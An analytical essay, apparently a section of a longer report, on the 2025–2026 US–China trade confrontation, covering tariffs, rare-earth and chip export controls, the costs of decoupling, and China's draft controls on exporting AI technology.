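The most dangerous period would be the years between FDA approval and the opening of the first American factory. Demand would be at its highest, nearly all production would be in China, and a threat to stop shipments would affect millions of people who had just learned that they could be cured. The US government could shorten that period by requiring licences for important Chinese drugs to include the right and the knowledge to make them in the United States. The requirement would have to apply while the drugs were still in early trials, when a Chinese company would have more reason to agree and nobody would yet know which drug was the cure.

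## The trade confrontation of 2025 and the limits of decoupling

The United States came closest to a sudden economic break with China in April 2025, when it raised tariffs high enough to stop much of the trade between the two countries. Trump acted over fentanyl and the trade deficit, not in response to a Chinese breakthrough. Within five weeks both governments had backed down, and by the end of the year the United States had also relaxed or postponed several technology controls, partly to protect its supply of Chinese minerals.

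### From 10% to 145%

Trump put a 10% tariff on all Chinese goods in February 2025, saying Beijing had not dealt with its part in the fentanyl trade, and doubled it to 20% in March. China at first responded selectively, with tariffs on American cars, machinery, fuel and farm products. On 2 April Trump announced a further 34%, and China matched it two days later. According to the Deccan Herald's timeline, the United States raised the 34% tariff to 84% on 8 April and to 125% on 9 April. China raised its own tariffs each time, then called the American strategy "a joke" and said it would ignore further increases.

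With the earlier 20%, the new American tariffs came to 145%. Older tariffs, dating back to 2018, came on top of that. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026) gives rough averages that include them:

| Date | US tariffs on Chinese goods | Chinese tariffs on US goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7% | 8% |
| 2019 | 19% | 21% |
| March 2025 | 39% | 21% |
| April 2025, at the peak | 164% | 146% |
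| May 2025 | 49% | 31% |
| November 2025 | 39% | 31% |
| February 2026 | 34% | 31% |
| July 2026 | 36.5% | 31% |

At the peak tariff rate, a toy that cost $10 at the port would have cost its American importer $26.40. The World Economic Forum (2025) described the threat as a near-embargo.

Both governments made exceptions almost at once. On 11 April the United States exempted smartphones and computers from the 125% tariff, because Americans bought most of their smartphones from China and no other country could supply enough quickly. China quietly exempted some American goods that its own factories needed, including certain chips and ethane, a gas used to make plastics.

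### Magnets for chips

China bought much less from the United States than it sold there, so it had fewer imports to tax. It turned to export controls instead. On 4 April it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers use these magnets in electric motors, and arms manufacturers use them in missiles and aircraft. China refined about 90% of the world's rare earths.

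The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth metals and compounds from all countries in 2024, compared with $439 billion of goods of every kind from China. But a carmaker that runs out of rare-earth magnets can't finish its cars, whereas it can pay a tariff and continue production. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week in May because it didn't have enough magnets.

On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, the United States cut its new tariffs from 145% to 30% for 90 days, and China cut its own from 125% to 10%. American retailers had warned Trump about empty shelves, and Chinese factories had reported a sharp fall in export orders, so it is hard to attribute this first retreat to either side's leverage alone.

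China had promised in Geneva to drop the measures it had taken since early April, but it was slow to approve magnet exports. According to the *Timeline of US Trade War with China*, the United States responded in late May by ordering some companies to stop shipping certain goods to China and threatening to revoke Chinese students' visas. The blocked goods included chip design software. After talks in London in June, some Chinese magnet makers began to receive export licences, and in early July Washington lifted the software restrictions. Later that month it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the bargain over magnets.

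Washington had justified its chip controls on national security grounds, and successive administrations had insisted that the controls were not negotiable. Lutnick's remark suggests that a shortage of magnets was enough to make Washington bargain over them.

The two governments escalated and then backed down again in the autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed one, which brought in thousands of subsidiaries. On 9 October Beijing announced far broader rare-earth controls, some of which would apply to goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened another 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and each side suspended its new rule for a year. The United States also cut its tariffs by ten percentage points, and China committed to buying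 American soybeans through 2028, according to the White House account summarised in EY's *US President announces new trade and economic deal with China* (2025). China had imported no American soybeans that September, so farmers as well as carmakers wanted a deal.

Trump might have settled anyway, because he wanted a summit and falling markets had already worried him in April. But twice in six months the United States had taken a step towards separating from Chinese technology and then reversed it in a deal that also covered rare earths. China's dependence on American customers helped bring it to the Geneva talks, but after that American dependence on Chinese minerals seems to have had more influence.

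### A truce in instalments

The Supreme Court took away part of Trump's leverage in February 2026, when it struck down the tariffs he had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The administration replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff and then, in July, with a 12.5% tariff over China's failure to ban imports made with forced labour. China Briefing's *US-China relations in the Trump 2.0 era* (2025) reports that Beijing was willing to accept replacement tariffs of up to 20%, the total agreed in Busan. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials were planning another tariff, of 7.5%, over excess factory capacity. The two would add up to exactly 20%, so American officials seem to have been keeping their tariffs within what China would accept.

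The United States and China kept restricting each other's technology despite the tariff truce. In June the Pentagon added 188 names, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, to its list of Chinese military companies. China put ten American companies on its export control list and barred its government departments from buying from 46 defence firms. In late July the United States blocked new models of foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters, and a week later China banned exports of drones and drone parts to the United States. China's Commerce Ministry called the response "restrained", and Xi still went to Washington in September.

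The trade terms of that summit were modest. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the White House's summary:

- The two sides agreed to recommend lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction.
- China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028.
- A Board of Trade, which the leaders had chartered in May, began to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, and a Board of Investment gave the governments somewhere to discuss investment disputes.
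- The two sides were still working on American shortages of rare earths, with the aim of returning shipments to "appropriate levels".

The last item matters most here because, seventeen months after China's first controls, the United States was still asking for enough minerals. The $30 billion in tariff relief would cover only about a tenth of US imports from China in 2025. The purchase promises are somewhat doubtful, since China fell well short of those it made in the 2020 trade deal.

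The two governments had not finalised the tariff cuts by 9 November, when China extended the truce to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported. Beijing has only suspended its 24% additional tariff and some of its mineral controls, so it could restore them in January. The Shenzhen meeting, ten days after the extension, changed no tariffs, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the unfinished deal and the new American chip rule would test the truce.

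### How far the two economies have separated

American imports of Chinese goods fell from $539 billion in 2018 to $439 billion in 2024, and then to about $308 billion in 2025. China's share of all American goods imports fell from 21% to about 9% between 2018 and 2025. These figures overstate how far the two economies have separated, because companies in Vietnam and Mexico now assemble many products for Americans from Chinese parts. The United States would still suffer if those parts stopped arriving.

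Losing American customers would hurt China less now than in 2018, because it has found others. Its exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but its total exports grew and its trade surplus reached a record of nearly $1.2 trillion. By September 2026 its exports were more than 36% higher than a year earlier, partly because of demand for AI-related products, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

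Investment fell earlier and further than trade. The research firm Rhodium Group counted $46 billion of Chinese direct investment in the United States in 2016 and only about $5 billion in 2018. Investment has not recovered since. The drop came as Beijing restricted the flow of money abroad and Washington examined Chinese purchases more strictly. Tariffs had barely begun, so they cannot explain most of it.

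Scientific ties have weakened less than investment. American universities had about 370,000 Chinese students in the 2018–19 academic year and about 266,000 in 2024–25, a fall of 28%. An analysis for the journal *Nature* in 2022 found that the number of researchers who listed both a Chinese and an American affiliation on their papers had fallen by more than 20% in three years. The pandemic, visa rules and a Justice Department programme that investigated scientists with links to China each explain part of the decline. A Chinese breakthrough would therefore come when the two countries are less closely tied than in 2018, though still far more closely than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1957.

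### What a full break would cost

Estimates of the cost of decoupling vary widely depending on their assumptions. In January 2023, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the long-term loss from a breakdown in trade at between 0.2% of world output, if barriers are limited and companies can easily find new suppliers, and 7%, if the split is severe and adjustment is costly. In a world economy of about $110 trillion, that is $220 billion to $7.7 trillion a year. The IMF staff estimated that some countries could lose 8% to 12% of their output if the split also stopped technology from spreading between countries.

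During the tariff fight of April 2025, the World Trade Organization projected that goods trade between the United States and China could fall by as much as 80%, and that splitting the world into two blocs could eventually reduce world output by nearly 7%.

These high figures are for a much wider split than one between two countries. If Europe, India and Brazil kept trading with both, companies could reroute a lot of business and the loss would be smaller. But long-term models mostly describe economies that have had years to adapt, so they are a poor guide to the first few months, when a factory may have no other source for one cheap part. In 2025, officials probably worried less about slightly lower output in ten years than about idle car plants and farmers with unsold soybeans.

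If a president responded to a Chinese breakthrough with a broad cut in trade with China, and this cost the United States 1% of its output, the loss would be about $300 billion a year, or more than $2,000 per household. Stopping the sale of advanced chips to China costs far less, and most of the burden falls on a few companies. A broad cut would be worth the extra money only if it slowed China's programme much more than the chip controls did, and banning Chinese shoes or furniture would hardly slow it at all.

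### Controls and Chinese self-reliance

Even narrow export controls have a drawback that takes years to appear. In April 2018 the United States stopped American companies from selling parts to ZTE, which had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. Trump let it resume after an appeal from Xi, a $1 billion fine and a change of management, but other Chinese companies had seen how easily Washington could shut one of them down.

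The Commerce Department next targeted Huawei, putting it on the Entity List in 2019 and cutting it off in 2020 from advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. In 2023, sooner than many American officials had expected, it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker.

American export controls helped Chinese chipmakers partly by giving them, in effect, a protected market, which Beijing's subsidies had struggled to create. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies usually bought Nvidia's chips because they were better and came with better software. Domestic chipmakers therefore had few large customers, little revenue to spend on research and few engineers reporting faults. Suppose Chinese companies spend $40 billion a year on AI chips and domestic makers put a fifth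 of their sales into research. Increasing the domestic makers' market share from 10% to 40%, close to their actual share in 2025, would raise their annual research spending from $0.8 billion to $3.2 billion.

By 2026 Beijing was itself protecting the Chinese market for AI chips. After Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, the US Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January. Chinese customs officers were told that same month to block the chip, according to the AI newsletter article *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026). Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had made no money from H200 sales in China. Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese makers. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and SMIC planned to double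 its production of chips of roughly the same generation as the one in Huawei's 2023 phone.

Jordamøn argues that Washington taught Beijing not to rely on American chips by restricting them, permitting them and restricting them again. This argument is persuasive, but it can be overstated. Chinese leaders wanted to replace foreign technology before the ZTE case, as the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 shows. And Huawei's new chip helps run DeepSeek's V4 model for users, which is easier than training a frontier model from scratch.

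Defenders of export controls have good evidence that the controls still limit China's computing power. SMIC cannot buy the newest chipmaking machines, so it has to make its best chips on older ones, which takes more steps and wastes more chips. Huawei still supplies only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Moonshot and Zhipu expect chip shortages to delay their new models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits American controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

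Both arguments can be right over different periods. Suppose that without controls, Chinese laboratories would have four units of computing power today, and that this would double every year. Controls leave them with one unit, but the push for self-reliance makes their computing power triple every year. After three years they have 27 units instead of 32, so the controls are still holding them back. After four years they have 81 instead of 64, and the controls have backfired. If self-reliance raised growth only from 2 to 2.2 times a year, they would need more than 14 years to reach the level they would have had without controls.

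Nobody knows the real growth rates. So far the chip shortage is more visible than any acceleration in Chinese chipmaking, so export controls have more likely delayed a Chinese AGI than hastened one, at least if it arrives in the next two or three years. For a breakthrough in the 2030s, the effect could go either way. The worst policy would be to keep alternating between tightening and loosening the controls, because each new restriction gives Chinese companies a reason to support domestic chipmakers, and loosening it later gives up some of the time gained.

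The administration has done some of this. In November 2026, while the trade truce was still in force, it tightened controls again with a rule on chips in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department skipped the usual public consultation and gave companies with pending sales 90 days to get licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Rare-earth shipments had not returned to normal, so Washington was accepting some risk of retaliation.

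### Beijing's own controls on AI

China has begun to write export controls for technologies where it is strong. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would restrict or prohibit exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, gives the official view that this is routine management aimed at no particular country. Chinese analysts quoted in the article say that China used to import technology and now exports it too.

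The AI rules would apply to the most capable systems. Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, reports that exporting a model's core technology would require a licence if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's top ten. (President Biden's 2023 order on AI set the same computing threshold for the American models that companies had to report.) China would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and software that generates and modifies malicious code by itself.

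Exporters would need a licence to sell a restricted technology to a foreigner, license it abroad or install an unpublished model on computers outside China. But foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites or requests to a company's servers. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so Kimi K3's weights would remain available. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted because it is above the parameter limit and has not been published.

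The Manus case shows that Beijing wants to prevent American companies from acquiring AI developed in China. Manus developed an AI agent in China, then moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators opened an investigation within two weeks and banned the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus confirmed that it would stay independent.

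These rules are only a draft, and the government may soften them, but they weaken the assumption that Chinese companies would release a breakthrough freely, as they have many of their best models. Companies had good reason to publish models that trailed American ones, because doing so won them users. A Chinese laboratory that was clearly ahead would have less need to publish, and the state would have more reason to object. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

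The draft would suit a government that wanted Americans to use a Chinese AGI without being able to keep it. A hospital that has downloaded a model can run it for years, whatever happens between the two governments. If the hospital instead sends every request to a server in Hangzhou, Beijing could cut it off within hours, and the hospital could not stockpile access as a carmaker can stockpile magnets. The biomedical rules would similarly forbid the sale of intellectual property in some new cell and gene therapies, but make it easy to license therapies while keeping ownership.

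According to a news summary by China Money Network, Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the draft showed how fragile the truce was and that the United States might soon retaliate. Within days, China was protesting an American order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) called the order discriminatory. Neither move affected many users immediately, but for the first time both governments were trying to limit Americans' use of Chinese AI, for opposite reasons.

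### The will to separate, and the cost

A Chinese breakthrough would make more Americans want to cut ties with China. Depending on the breakthrough, it could also make cutting them more expensive. If China could break common encryption, that would give Americans nothing new to buy, so separation would cost about the same as before. If China had the best AI model, American companies without access would be at a disadvantage against foreign competitors that had it. If China had a cure for a common disease, a wide break could lead to deaths as well as financial losses, and would probably be politically impossible.

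None of these advances would change what the United States already needs from China. If a Chinese laboratory announced AGI, American carmakers would still need Chinese magnets. Drug supplies would also remain exposed, since the Congressional Research Service estimates that about 80% of the world's drug production relies on active ingredients from China. China, in turn, would still be short of chips to run its AGI.

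Alarm could also lead officials to accept economic damage that they refused to accept in 2025. Trump was then defending a tariff policy, and voters could see little reason to put up with empty shelves. A president who believed that China was about to gain a decisive advantage might tolerate months of factory closures, and the public might agree, as it has in wars. Washington retreated in 2025 in a dispute over the trade deficit, and it would probably bear much more economic pain to protect its own security.

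Both countries are also using the truce to make a future break less damaging. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company plans to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. China is replacing American chips and finding other buyers for its exports. These precautions are sensible for each government, but they reduce the mutual dependence that stopped the escalation in 2025. If a breakthrough came in 2027, the shortages that forced Washington to negotiate would mostly remain. By the early 2030s they might not, in which case a president who wanted to cut ties would have fewer reasons to stop.
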